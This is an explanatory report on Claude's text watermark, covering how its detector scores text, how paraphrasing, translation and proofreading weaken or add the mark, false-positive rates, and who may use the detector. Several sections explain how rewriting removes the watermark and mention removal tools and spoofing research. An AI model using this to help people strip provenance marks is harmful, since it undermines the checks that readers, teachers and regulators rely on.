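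A detector can avoid much of this dilution by scoring one stretch of text at a time. Mansouri and colleagues explain that a single score for a whole document averages stretches where the watermark is still strong with stretches where editing has destroyed it. An existing method, WinMax, instead scans the text in stretches of hundreds of tokens, called windows (unrelated to the context window), and uses the highest score of any window. Wang and Li suggest WinMax for text that someone may have edited.

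Such a search needs a higher threshold, because checking more windows gives more chances of a high score by luck. In the 1,600-token report, the toy detector could check 13 overlapping windows of 400 tokens, each starting 100 tokens after the last. It would need a threshold of about 3.2 for each window to keep the false-positive rate for the whole search at or below 1%. The window that best covers the pasted answer would score between 3.5 and 4.0 on average. The detector would find the answer roughly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% for a single score over the whole report.

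Shorter windows can locate a passage more precisely, but they contain less evidence. In the database report, about 37% of the 5,454 tokens carried a usable signal. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* presents a method for calculating, with 95% confidence, the minimum share of marked tokens in any passage a reader selects. That minimum was 15.9% for the whole report, but it fell to 11.9% for the best 512-token window, 4.7% for the best 256-token window and 1.6% for the best 128-token window.

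The method can establish that more tokens are marked when it assesses several passages together. The researchers selected three passages with 1,868 tokens in total, nearly all of them marked. Assessing the passages separately gave lower bounds of 41, 23 and 209 marked tokens, or 273 in total, while assessing them together raised the lower bound to 674. The method also gives more weight to tokens whose neighbours look marked, so adding unmarked text around a marked passage made little difference in simulations.

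Anthropic hasn't said whether its detector checks a text section by section or calculates one score for the whole text. Until it does, a low score for a long document is hard to interpret, because the document could still contain several paragraphs copied directly from Claude.

### No published test of edited Claude text

A direct test would be to edit Claude's text by known amounts and run each version through Anthropic's detector. Anthropic has published no such results. Nemecek and colleagues used open models because no public tool could test Claude's watermark, and Desyatirikov had requested access to the detector but did not have it.

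The lack of a public detector also makes it hard to tell whether tools for removing the watermark work. According to Nemecek and colleagues, one such tool on the code-sharing site GitHub received more than ten thousand stars (user endorsements) within a week of Anthropic's announcement. Nobody had published evidence that it worked, and its users had no way to check.

Access to a detector may not be enough if it returns only a yes or a no. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports this problem with Google's Gemini, whose public interfaces gave no detection scores, so the researchers had to measure the effect of edits on the open model Gemma-2-9b-it instead. With a yes or a no, a tester can find the point at which an edited text drops below the detection threshold, but only a score would show how much the watermark had weakened before then and how close the text was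 to passing as unmarked.

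## Does the watermark survive paraphrasing and translation?

The watermark often doesn't survive if someone other than Claude paraphrases or translates the text. Anthropic warns on its help page that Claude's text may have no detectable mark after heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. Similarly, in tests on open models, paraphrasing left part of the pattern, often too little to detect, and translation left almost none. But when Claude itself rewrites or translates a text, the new version has a new watermark.

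| Who rewrites the text | Claude's original watermark | New watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A person, in their own words | Weaker, depending on how many of Claude's phrases remain | None |
| Another AI model, as a paraphrase | Weaker, often too weak to detect | Possibly the other company's, which Anthropic's key cannot read |
| Another company's translation tool | Almost or completely gone | Possibly the other company's |
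| Claude, as a rewrite or translation | Mostly gone, along with the old wording | Claude's |

All the detection rates in this section come from tests on open models.

### Only unbroken phrases still count

A light edit keeps most of the word order, but a paraphrase changes both the words and the contexts that determine which words match the watermark. With a four-token context window, a detector can use only six tokens from an unbroken run of ten original tokens, because the first four no longer have their full original context. It can use none from a run of four.

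Suppose Claude writes "The weather today was cold and overcast with some rain", and someone paraphrases it as "It was cold and overcast today with some rain". Eight of the nine words come from Claude's sentence. But the longest unbroken run, "was cold and overcast", has only four words, so the new sentence contains no evidence of the watermark. With a one-token window, five of the words would still count as evidence.

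Names, quotations and technical terms are the most likely to survive a paraphrase intact. The model had few alternatives to those words when it generated them, so they carry little of the watermark. A paraphrase can therefore remove more of the watermark than the amount of unchanged text suggests.

### Paraphrases by another model

Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) tested paraphrasing in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, continue web pages for 200 tokens at a time. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable chat model, then rewrote the watermarked passages, keeping their meaning and tone. They ran the test three times with 500 watermarked passages each. When the detection threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of Llama's unwatermarked English text, paraphrasing reduced the share of SynthID-Text passages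 detected from 99.9% to 42.3%. When it was set to wrongly flag 5%, the detector found the watermark in 60.7% of the paraphrases.

More thorough rewriting leaves less. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SemField*, had small open models continue 500 news articles and compared several kinds of paraphrase. These are the true-positive rates for SynthID-Text on two of the models, again at 1% false positives:

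| Type of paraphrase | Qwen3-1.7B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% |
| Sentence by sentence (two tools) | 59% and 71% | 54% and 59% |
| Whole text, by a specialised paraphrasing model | 19% | 22% |
| Whole text, by a much larger language model | 11% | 8% |

We can use these rates to estimate roughly how much of the signal survived. If scores vary as they do in the toy detector, a true-positive rate of 99.9% means an average score of about 5.4 and a rate of 42.3% means about 2.1, so the paraphrases in Schäfer and colleagues' test kept about 40% of the signal. The true share could be lower, because the original average could be above 5.4 and barely change a rate so close to 100%. The same calculation gives about a fifth for the most thorough rewrites in Gumma and colleagues' test.

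Both tests started from nearly perfect detection, but detection of Claude's watermark probably starts lower. If a paraphrase left 40% of the weaker signal found in Nemecek and colleagues' chat-model tests, the toy detector would detect the watermark in about 7% of 200-token passages, down from 39%.

### The forensic test with 58 losses out of 59

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether watermark evidence would meet the standards of US federal courts. They had a small model paraphrase passages in which a detector had found the SynthID-Text watermark. The detector no longer found the watermark in 58 of the 59 paraphrases.

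The 59 paraphrases come from only six passages, so they provide much less evidence than paraphrases of 59 separate passages would. Google's Gemma-2-9b-it wrote 30 watermarked passages of just 50 tokens each, two for each of 15 prompts, and the detector found the watermark in six of them (20%). The paraphrasing model then made up to 15 attempts at each passage, and Tamim and Khan discarded those that changed the meaning too much or the wording too little.

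The six passages had also passed only narrowly. The detector reported a watermark for scores above 0.53, no watermark below 0.47, and "uncertain" in between. Tamim and Khan put its usable range at 0.487 to 0.558, so any passing score was less than 0.03 above the threshold. The other 24 unedited passages all came out as "uncertain". Of the 58 paraphrases that lost their positive result, 56 moved to "uncertain" and two to "no watermark".

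This low starting rate affects how to interpret the 98%. Chance has a large effect on the score of a 50-token passage, so the few passages that pass do so partly by luck. Their paraphrases are unlikely to be as lucky, so many would fall below the threshold even if much of the watermark remained. The toy detector would flag only about 3% of 50-token paraphrases that kept 40% of their signal.

Tamim and Khan multiply the 20% detection rate by the 1.7% survival rate among detected texts to get an effective detection rate of about 0.3%. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on a positive result for a very short passage, particularly since the same detector flagged some human writing. It is weak evidence about a full page of text, and Tamim and Khan call for tests on longer passages and larger samples.

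In WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarks cited by Tamim and Khan, Liang and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 99.8% of unedited texts and 49.8% of moderately paraphrased ones. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every watermark they tested.

### Long texts and human rewriting

As long as some of the signal remains, more text can make it detectable. The table shows how often the toy detector, with a 1% false-positive rate, would flag paraphrases of different lengths.

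| Tokens | Unedited | 40% of signal left | 20% of signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 15% | 3% | 2% |
| 200 | About 70% | 11% | 4% |
| 800 | Over 99% | 49% | 12% |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 89% | 29% |

Paraphrasing that hides the watermark in a short email might therefore leave it detectable in a 1,500-word essay (about 2,000 tokens). A very thorough rewrite would probably hide it in both.

*SemTrace* (2026) summarises earlier reliability studies, including one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues from 2024, which found that some evidence of a watermark can survive moderate rewriting by people or machines if the detector has enough text. Newer tests suggest that thorough rewriting by current models leaves much less. Gumma and colleagues also tested KGW, the watermark Kirchenbauer and colleagues had developed. After the most thorough rewrite, the detector found it in 11% of the texts from one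 model and 4% of those from another.

Better detectors may recover part of the loss. Mansouri and colleagues' detector still reached an AUROC of 0.912 on 1,500-token texts that models had paraphrased eight times in a row, though the quality of the text had badly deteriorated by then. With the same AUROC, the toy detector would catch only about a third of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

There is less evidence about rewriting by hand, because the 2026 paraphrase tests described here used software. The watermark is in Claude's wording, not its ideas, so how much survives a manual rewrite should likewise depend on how many unbroken phrases the person keeps. A student who takes an argument from Claude but writes every sentence independently produces unmarked text. Anthropic says it is "arguable" whether text still counts as AI-generated after a rewrite that replaces every word.

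### Translation by another tool

A translation replaces nearly every token, so almost none of the original phrases remain intact. Apart from names, numbers and untranslated quotations, the detector checks words that Claude did not choose.

Schäfer and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini translate their watermarked English passages. At the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flagged 2.3% of the German translations and 2.5% of the French ones. At the 5% threshold, it flagged 6.1% and 6.9%. Those rates are only slightly above the false-positive rates, and the excess may not come from the watermark. The researchers set the thresholds on English text and warn that unmarked German or French could score differently.

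WaterPark gave a higher figure for SynthID-Text after translation, 23.2%. The procedures may have differed. For instance, translating an English text into another language and back can restore some of the original phrases, which can't happen in a text that stays in German. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that watermarks of this kind do not survive translation.

A negative result on a translated document is therefore almost no evidence about whether Claude wrote the original. Checking the original, if it still exists, would be far more informative.

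### When Claude rewrites or translates

Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries a watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it. This applies whether a person, Claude or another company's model wrote the original. If a novelist writes a chapter in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation is watermarked and the Polish text stays unmarked.

Rewriting works the same way, but the strength of the new watermark depends on how much Claude changes. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, only those corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them to detect it. If Claude rephrases every sentence, the result should be about as detectable as other Claude text of the same kind and length. Between these extremes, detectability depends on how many words Claude chose and how much freedom it had in choosing them.

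Text from before Claude had a watermark can also acquire one later, if a current model rewrites it.

Wang and Li demonstrated the effect with ByteMark, their own watermark. They had three other models rewrite watermarked passages while adding the same watermark with the same key. The detector could still separate the results from human writing. Wang and Li point out that the detector was picking up the new watermark, so the test does not show that the old one survived.

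Companies don't currently share a key in this way. If another company's model rewrites Claude's text and adds its own watermark, Anthropic's detector can't read the new watermark and can only check for whatever remains of Claude's.

The strength of the new watermark may also vary by language. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in eleven languages that found watermarks easier to detect in some than in others. Anthropic has published no figures for Claude in any language.

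### Watermarks based on meaning

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, so researchers have tried to put the watermark in the meaning. Their methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

SemField, the watermark that Gumma and colleagues propose, works on whole sentences. The key determines a secret direction, ω, in the space of possible embeddings. The language model writes 64 candidates for each new sentence, and the software keeps the one that brings the document closest to that direction. To check a text, the detector adds up the embeddings of all its sentences to get a total, A, and calculates:

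Z = ω · A / ‖A‖

Dividing by the length of A stops a repeated sentence from counting as extra evidence. In unmarked text, Z averages zero and has a standard deviation of one, like the toy detector's score.

A paraphrased sentence contains different tokens but has a similar embedding, so the score falls less. On OPT-1.3B, the most thorough rewrite reduced SemField's average score from 4.4 to 3.1, and the detector still found the watermark in 69% of the texts, compared with 8% for SynthID-Text. Across all three models and both versions of SemField, the detection rate after this rewrite ranged from 66% to 76%.

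Schäfer and colleagues' own method, DEW, still works one token at a time, but it gives similar words similar bonuses, even across languages, so a synonym or a translation can keep part of the signal. They compared it with other methods on the same 200-token passages. GPT-4o-mini also judged each watermarked text against an unwatermarked one. In the table, a preference of zero means no difference in quality, and a negative number means the unwatermarked text won more often.

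| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrase | German | French | Preference | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | −0.002 | 4.3 |
| DEW (stronger setting) | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% | −0.108 | 4.8 |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | −0.048 | 10.2 |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% | −0.261 | 7.2 |
| k-SemStamp | 81.9% | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | +0.088 | 56.8 |

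All the methods except SynthID-Text use meaning, but the benefits vary widely. ATW does best on paraphrases and fails on translations, because it uses the meaning of the preceding text but not of the word being chosen. DEW uses both. When Schäfer and colleagues stopped a weaker version of DEW from using the meaning of the candidate words, detection in German fell from 43.8% to 4.3%. k-SemStamp, which sorts sentences into clusters by meaning, did worse than SynthID-Text on paraphrases here and after the most thorough rewrite in Gumma and colleagues' test.

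The methods with better results can lower the quality of the text. For DEW and SIR, the judge more often preferred the unwatermarked text. But Gumma and colleagues found that SemField's text was about as predictable as that of the other methods, and predictability is a common proxy for fluency. In *PASA*, Ai and He (2026) also report a meaning-based watermark that resists strong paraphrasing without distorting the model's word probabilities.

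Speed is a bigger obstacle for methods that work on whole sentences, because they discard most of what the model writes. Wang and Li measured four earlier methods of this type and found that they ran at 0.8% to 28.6% of the model's normal speed. The model had to generate between 10 and 119 tokens for each token in the final text. SemField wasn't among the four, but it uses 64 candidates per sentence, so its slowdown is probably similar.

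These detectors also depend on the embedding model used to make the watermark. When Wang and Li substituted a different one, average detection fell from over 90% to between 4% and 9%. A provider would have to keep the old embedding model running for as long as it wanted to check old texts.

SynthID-Text, by contrast, is fast and had almost no measurable effect on quality in Schäfer and colleagues' test. That may be why companies with very large numbers of users have chosen it despite its weakness against paraphrasing. The AI Act requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves open how much extra computing a provider should accept.

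### Can any watermark be permanent?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2024) proves that someone who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites of it can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the theorem depends on those assumptions, and that it rules out a permanent watermark but does not show that every watermark is easy to remove.

In measurements, the watermark can survive light editing but often doesn't survive a paraphrase. These results don't support either of two complaints that were common among users after Anthropic's announcement, that the watermark was useless because anyone could remove it or that it was inescapable.

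On 17 August, three days after Anthropic named its method, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr) reported in *Claude的文字水印，成功把人类套路了* (2026) that developers were already posting tools for removing the watermark on GitHub. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody has shown that such tools work.

The results for open models make it plausible that a tool that rewrites the whole text would weaken Claude's watermark, but they don't show that any particular tool does so, or weakens it enough to avoid detection. A tool that only removes hidden characters would have no effect, because Claude's watermark doesn't use any. Ordinary AI-detection software can't show whether the watermark is gone, because it checks for typical AI phrasing and doesn't have Anthropic's key. A text that passes may still carry the watermark.

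## What does a detection result show about who wrote a text?

A positive result means that Claude probably chose some of the words in a text. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited a person's writing. On its help page, Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", partly because people may change a text or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it.

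A positive result also doesn't show where the ideas came from. A scientist might spend two years on an experiment and have Claude write up the results, while a colleague takes an idea from Claude and writes every sentence of a paper alone. Only the scientist's paper would carry the watermark. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even a perfect detector could be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually. Anthropic says the watermark also has no bearing on who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

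### When Claude proofreads a human draft

The detection result for a text that Claude has proofread depends on how much Claude changed and how long the text is. Anthropic's two accounts of proofreading can therefore both be true, though they seem to conflict. In its August post, the company says that proofread text gives the watermark very little to attach to. On its help page, it lists proofreading among the uses that can leave a mark on other people's work.

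When Claude returns a corrected essay, it generates the whole essay again, but it has almost no choice about the words it copies, so they carry almost no watermark. Some corrections don't involve a real choice either, such as changing "recieve" to "receive".

The table shows how often the toy detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, would flag the returned text. Words that Claude chose freely match the key 60% of the time, as before, and all other words match 50% of the time.

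| Share of tokens Claude chose | 400 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 3% | 8% | 37% |
| 30% | 13% | 64% | Over 99% |
| All | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A few corrections by Claude in a short essay make almost no difference to whether the detector flags it. But if Claude chooses one word in ten in a 10,000-token chapter (about 7,500 words) and a person writes the rest, the detector flags the chapter more than a third of the time.

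An experiment on essays found a larger effect from grammar correction. In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) told an open model to correct only spelling and grammar and leave the wording and style alone. The model added a watermark different from Claude's. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of unmarked texts, the detector flagged 4% of the original essays and 25.5% of the corrected ones. This shows that a request for light proofreading can leave a detectable mark. The 25.5% is not an estimate for Claude, because the experiment used small models, which may have changed more than the instruction allowed, and a more lenient threshold than the toy detector's.

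### Rewrites, summaries and quotations

Suppose one engineer gives Claude ten pages of rough notes and asks for a readable report, and another asks for a report on the same subject without providing notes. If Claude fully rewrites the notes, the two reports should get similar scores.

When Claude writes a summary, it chooses most of the wording, but the facts and arguments come from the source. If Claude summarises a colleague's research, the summary carries the watermark even though every finding in it is the colleague's. But many summaries are too short to test reliably. The toy detector would flag a 100-word summary only about half the time.

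When Claude critiques a chapter, the watermark is in Claude's comments. The chapter stays unmarked unless the writer copies Claude's wording into it. Critique therefore differs from proofreading, translation and summarisation, although *No way to opt out*, a writer's blog post on Rands in Repose, lists all four as things that watermark text.

People can also copy Claude's text by quoting it. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* includes a warning from Jeff Gamet, who had pasted a quotation from Anthropic's website into a post written without AI. Gamet thought the post would very likely show up as AI-generated if Anthropic had used Claude to write or edit the quoted passage.

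A short quotation from Claude is unlikely to cause a positive result. If a 1,000-token post contains a 60-token quotation from Claude, the toy detector flags it about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a post without one. A quotation of several hundred tokens could be enough for a positive result, particularly if the detector scores the post in sections. The result would then correctly identify the quotation as Claude's but wrongly suggest that Claude wrote the rest of the post.

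A text might also test positive even though Claude wrote none of it. Earp notes that researchers have learned enough about a model's watermark by querying the model repeatedly to make other text appear watermarked. Tamim and Khan cite research suggesting that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit traces of the watermark. Neither finding came from tests on Claude.

### How many flagged texts are really Claude's?

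The chance that a flagged text is Claude's depends partly on the base rate, which is how common Claude's writing is among the texts checked. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a flagged text has a 99% chance of being Claude's.

As an illustration, take a true-positive rate of 59%, which Nemecek and colleagues measured for 400-token answers from Gemma, and a false-positive rate of 1%. If someone checks 10,000 texts, the results depend on how many of them Claude wrote:

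| Base rate | Claude's texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Flagged texts that are Claude's | Unflagged texts that are Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,950 | 50 | 98% | 29% |
| 10% | 590 | 90 | 87% | 4% |
| 1% | 59 | 99 | 37% | 0.4% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three cases. At a base rate of 1%, however, most of the flagged texts are false positives, because the 9,900 other texts produce more lucky scores than the 100 texts from Claude produce correct ones. For any base rate b, the share of flagged texts that are Claude's is:

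b × true-positive rate / (b × true-positive rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

Anthropic says that someone with the key can assign a probability that Claude generated a text. That probability depends on an assumed base rate, the share of texts in that setting that Claude generated. The assumed rate should be higher for texts that an editor already has good reason to suspect than for all the letters a newspaper receives.

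Routine checks can produce false accusations even when the error rate seems low. At a false positive rate of 1%, a teacher who tests 300 essays by students who never used Claude should expect about three false positives, and has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

A stricter threshold would make a flag more reliable, but the detector would miss more of Claude's texts. With the same signal strength and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the toy detector would have a true-positive rate of about 30%, so it would miss about 70% of Claude's texts. At a base rate of 1%, about 75% of flagged texts would be Claude's, up from 37%.

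As of early December 2026, Anthropic had not published a true-positive or false-positive rate for its detector. Neither its August post nor the 3 December version of its help page gives either rate. The percentages in the table therefore only show how the calculation works and aren't suitable for judging a real result from the detector.

### A test that flagged human writing

Tamim and Khan's forensic study is a rare source of false-positive figures for SynthID-Text. They had a model without a watermark paraphrase human-written texts, then ran the detector on the results. The detector falsely reported a watermark in 10 of 184 texts (5.4%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 9.7%). One was a standard typing-test sentence, which scored 0.566. Two other watermarking methods produced no false positives in 237 texts each.

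Because of the "uncertain" results described earlier, a court relying on this detector would also have had no clear answer for 80% of the unedited watermarked texts, which should have been the easiest to detect.

Part of the problem is that the detector used the same cutoff, 0.53, whatever the length of the text. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the standard deviation of an unmarked text's average score, which shrinks as the text gets longer:

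standard deviation = √(1 / (4 × layers × tokens))

If the detector used 30 layers, about 1% of unmarked 50-token texts would score above 0.53 by chance, but almost no unmarked 400-token texts would. A detector can avoid this difference by adjusting the cutoff to the length of the text.

The observed 5.4% is still higher than the formula predicts. Some of the texts may have been shorter than 50 tokens, as a typing-test sentence probably would be. Several paraphrases may also have come from the same original, in which case one phrase that scored high by chance could have caused more than one false positive. The study used a public version of SynthID-Text and very short texts, so its error rate doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's detector.

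Tamim and Khan also report that moving the threshold by 10% in either direction changed 93.6% of the verdicts. The threshold was 0.5, so a 10% move is 0.05, and the detector's usable scores covered a range of only about 0.07. A shift that large would change most verdicts even if the original threshold had been well chosen.

US federal courts consider whether a scientific method has a known error rate. Tamim and Khan argue that rates measured in a laboratory vary too much with the model, the settings and later edits to meet that test. Running the detector again doesn't help, because the same text always gets the same score.

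### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result means that the detector didn't find enough of Claude's watermark. It doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Claude may have written it, or another AI model may have, in any of these situations:

- The text came from a Claude model before Anthropic added watermarks to it.
- A developer changed the sampling settings on one of the six older models affected.
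- The passage is short, or consists mostly of code or exact facts.
- Someone heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it, or mixed it into other writing.
- Another company's model wrote it.

A negative result is particularly weak evidence in schools, because students can choose among many AI tools and may use one that doesn't watermark its text. In September 2026, Earp gave ChatGPT as an example of such a tool.

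A negative result is some evidence that a long, unedited text did not come from a Claude model with watermarked output. At the 10% base rate in the illustration above, a negative result lowers the chance that Claude wrote the text to about 4%.

### Allowing the detector to answer "inconclusive"

A single threshold puts every text in one of two groups, even when the evidence is too weak to decide. In October 2026, Delbianco and colleagues proposed a detector that can report that the evidence supports the presence of a watermark, that it does not, or that the result is inconclusive.

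They set separate limits for two mistakes. False attribution means reporting a watermark that isn't there, and false exclusion means ruling out one that is. They allow false attribution in 1% of unmarked texts and false exclusion in 10% of marked texts. The limit on false attribution is stricter because it can lead to an unfair accusation.

To apply these limits, the provider first collects texts that it knows are marked and texts that it knows are unmarked. They should resemble the disputed text in length, language and amount of editing. The detector then compares the new score with both groups:

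- p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked texts that score at least as high) / (number of unmarked texts + 1)
- p₁ = (1 + number of marked texts that score no higher) / (number of marked texts + 1)

If p₀ is 1% or less, the detector rules out "unmarked". If p₁ is 10% or less, it rules out "marked". If it rules out exactly one, it reports the other. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose each group has 499 texts. Two unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed text, so p₀ is 3/500, or 0.6%. Among the marked texts, 149 score no higher, so p₁ is 150/500, or 30%. The detector rules out "unmarked" and reports that the evidence supports the watermark. With fewer than 99 unmarked texts, p₀ could never be as low as 1%, so the detector could never rule out "unmarked".

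Delbianco and colleagues tested the method on simulated text with a one-layer watermark. False attribution averaged between 0.9% and 1.1%, and false exclusion between 9% and 10%. When an editor had replaced 10% of the tokens, the detector supported the watermark in 90% of marked texts at 3,200 tokens but only 24% at 200 tokens, where about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive.

The method can fail badly if the comparison texts are unsuitable. When the researchers used unedited texts as the comparison for texts with 15% of their tokens replaced, the rate of false exclusion rose from about 10% to between 80% and 99.8%. A detector set up on unedited Claude output could therefore wrongly exclude most edited texts. To prevent this, Delbianco and colleagues want each report to state whether the text falls within the range the provider has tested, and to return "inconclusive" if it doesn't.

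They also say that a report should never present a score as "the probability that AI wrote this". Their method limits how often the detector makes each kind of mistake, but it doesn't account for how common AI-written text is among the texts being checked.

### The dispute over proofread work

Many objections to the watermark came from people who write their own text and use Claude to tidy it. Daring Fireball argued that nobody could now use Claude for proofreading without risking having the whole piece falsely flagged as AI writing. Complex reported that the lawyer Peter Harrell thought it "ridiculous" to mark human writing as AI after a copy edit. The political scientist Maya Sen, who dictates a lot and uses AI to clean up the transcripts, said the change would make Claude much less useful. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that writers with dyslexia may work in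 a similar way.

According to CREATe, a copyright research centre, fiction writers also worried that readers hostile to AI writing might take a watermark as proof that a whole book was machine-made. In South Africa, *Claude AI watermarking is not definitive evidence, say SA experts* (Malinga, 2026) reported similar concerns about false claims of authorship.

Anthropic says the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a text that Claude has lightly proofread may contain too little of it to detect. The company also says the watermark is not evidence of authorship. CREATe largely agrees, arguing that what people assume from a watermark is more a problem of social norms than Anthropic's fault.

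Anthropic's first point is a reasonable answer to Harrell if the copy edit is light and the text is short. It is less reassuring for Sen, because turning spoken fragments into finished sentences may require many new words, even though removing "um" and repeated words from a transcript requires few. Anthropic's second point is correct, but it won't protect a writer from an editor or teacher who treats a positive result as proof.

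People who need the most help with their language are also likely to get the strongest watermark. Xie and colleagues found that grammar correction changed more in essays by non-native English speakers and left a stronger signal. When they set the threshold using 385 essays by native speakers and only five by non-native speakers, the detector flagged 12.7% of the non-native speakers' essays that had received only the permitted correction, compared with a target of 5%. Adjusting for the difference between the groups reduced the rate to 6.4–9.7%, depending on the method.

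This unfairness differs from the bias that researchers have found in detectors based on writing style. A watermark detector doesn't flag text because its English is simple or formulaic. The extra risk for non-native speakers comes from using permitted AI help. Those who write without AI should have roughly the same risk of a false positive as anyone else, provided the detector works equally well for the length, language and topic of their texts.

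The watermark cannot show whether Claude substantially altered a text or only helped with standard editing. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the marking duty in Article 50(2) does not apply when an AI system assists with standard editing and does not substantially alter the text or its meaning, but Anthropic applies the watermark to everything a supported model writes. Daring Fireball quotes the developer James Padolsey, who objects that this ignores the exemption and puts suspicion on honest users, while people who want to deceive can remove the mark by rewriting the text.

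For lawyers, the importance of a positive result depends on the court's rules. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that some US judges require disclosure whenever AI helps to prepare a filing, while others ask lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-generated material. A watermark in a proofread brief could be a fair reason to ask why the lawyer didn't disclose the use of AI where disclosure is required, but it wouldn't show whether the lawyer had checked the material. Holland & Hart therefore sees the watermark as a possible audit tool but not a test of authorship, and advises lawyers to keep a record of how they use AI.

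The AI Act requires publishers to label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that this duty does not apply when a person has substantively reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could therefore print a watermarked article without a label and still comply with the Act.

Teachers who ban AI drafting but allow grammar correction need a way to tell the two apart. Xie and colleagues suggest comparing each essay with others that have received only the permitted help, and flagging it only if its watermark is stronger than nearly all of theirs. When the rules allowed only grammar correction, this method, using 30 essays for comparison, caught almost every essay that a model had greatly expanded. It caught fewer than half of the essays in which the model had fixed awkward sentences as well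 as grammar.

Such a comparison still cannot catch students who disguise what Claude wrote. An academic in Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that a student could have Claude write an entire essay, then replace enough words to weaken the watermark and avoid being flagged. Another student might write every argument alone, ask Claude to improve the English and be flagged.

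## Who can run Anthropic's detector, and why is it not open to everyone?

Only organisations that Anthropic approves can run the detector. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, according to the 3 December version of Anthropic's help page. "Select enterprises" can also use it if they have to check their own Claude output to meet their duties under the AI Act. Anyone else can register interest through the online Claude Watermark Detector Access Request Form.

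Approved organisations connect their own software to the detector through an API and send it text. This lets Anthropic check the text for the watermark without sharing the key.

Most people who receive text from Claude are in none of these groups. Stellman (2026) noted on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people couldn't test for the watermark and that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

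### From "soon" to "select enterprises"

On 11 August, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) noted that Anthropic had announced the watermark but had not published a tool for detecting it in text. Three days later, Anthropic promised a detection API "soon" and said it was still working out the details. The private preview opened around 1 September, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A 2 September news briefing, *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (Renascence, 2026), relayed the news from the technology site The Decoder.

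The date makes sense legally, because those two models had no transition period and their text had to be detectable from launch.

Anthropic has since narrowed its wording about businesses. On 13 November, it still offered the detector to "enterprises" with their own duties under the Act, but by 3 December the page offered it to "select enterprises". Anthropic has not explained the edit. It may have tightened its policy or just described the existing one more accurately.

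A firm that sells a writing assistant built on Claude in the EU can itself be a provider under Article 50(2), with its own duty to make the assistant's text detectable. It can rely on Anthropic's watermark and detector, but it remains responsible for complying. If Anthropic doesn't select the firm to use the detector, the firm may be responsible for a watermark it can't check.

### What Anthropic has not told applicants

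Anthropic's help page doesn't explain what an applicant must show, how long a decision takes or whether a refused applicant can appeal. The EU Code refers to "verified" experts with a legitimate need, so Anthropic probably asks for some proof of the applicant's role.

The detector must calculate some kind of score, but it is also unclear whether the API returns that score or only a yes or no. In March 2026, PYMNTS reported that a draft of the Code would have required companies to let users verify content "with confidence scores". The final detection measures don't include that phrase, so a yes or no may be enough to comply.

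Anthropic warns about very short passages but gives no minimum length. The Code's glossary offers a rough guide. According to PPC Land, it defines very short text as anything under 200 tokens, a limit expected to fall as methods improve. Anthropic hasn't said whether its detector refuses very short texts, returns "inconclusive" or gives an unreliable answer.

How Anthropic handles submitted text matters most to newsrooms and lawyers. A reporter who wants to check a leaked memo may have to send the whole memo to Anthropic. The Code requires signatories to delete such text immediately after the check, but Anthropic's help page doesn't mention what happens to it.

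Nor does the page name any organisation that has access.

### What a student, freelancer or small publisher can do today

Individual students have no obvious way to use the detector, but a school or university can apply for access as an educational organisation. A student whose university reports a positive result can first ask which tool produced it, because ordinary AI-detection software does not check for the watermark.

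If the university used Anthropic's detector, the student can ask for a signed copy of the result. The Code requires signatories to let users download one that includes a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the text. If the hash of the submitted essay is different, the university tested a different version. Even a change in spacing would alter the hash, so both sides need the exact text that was tested.

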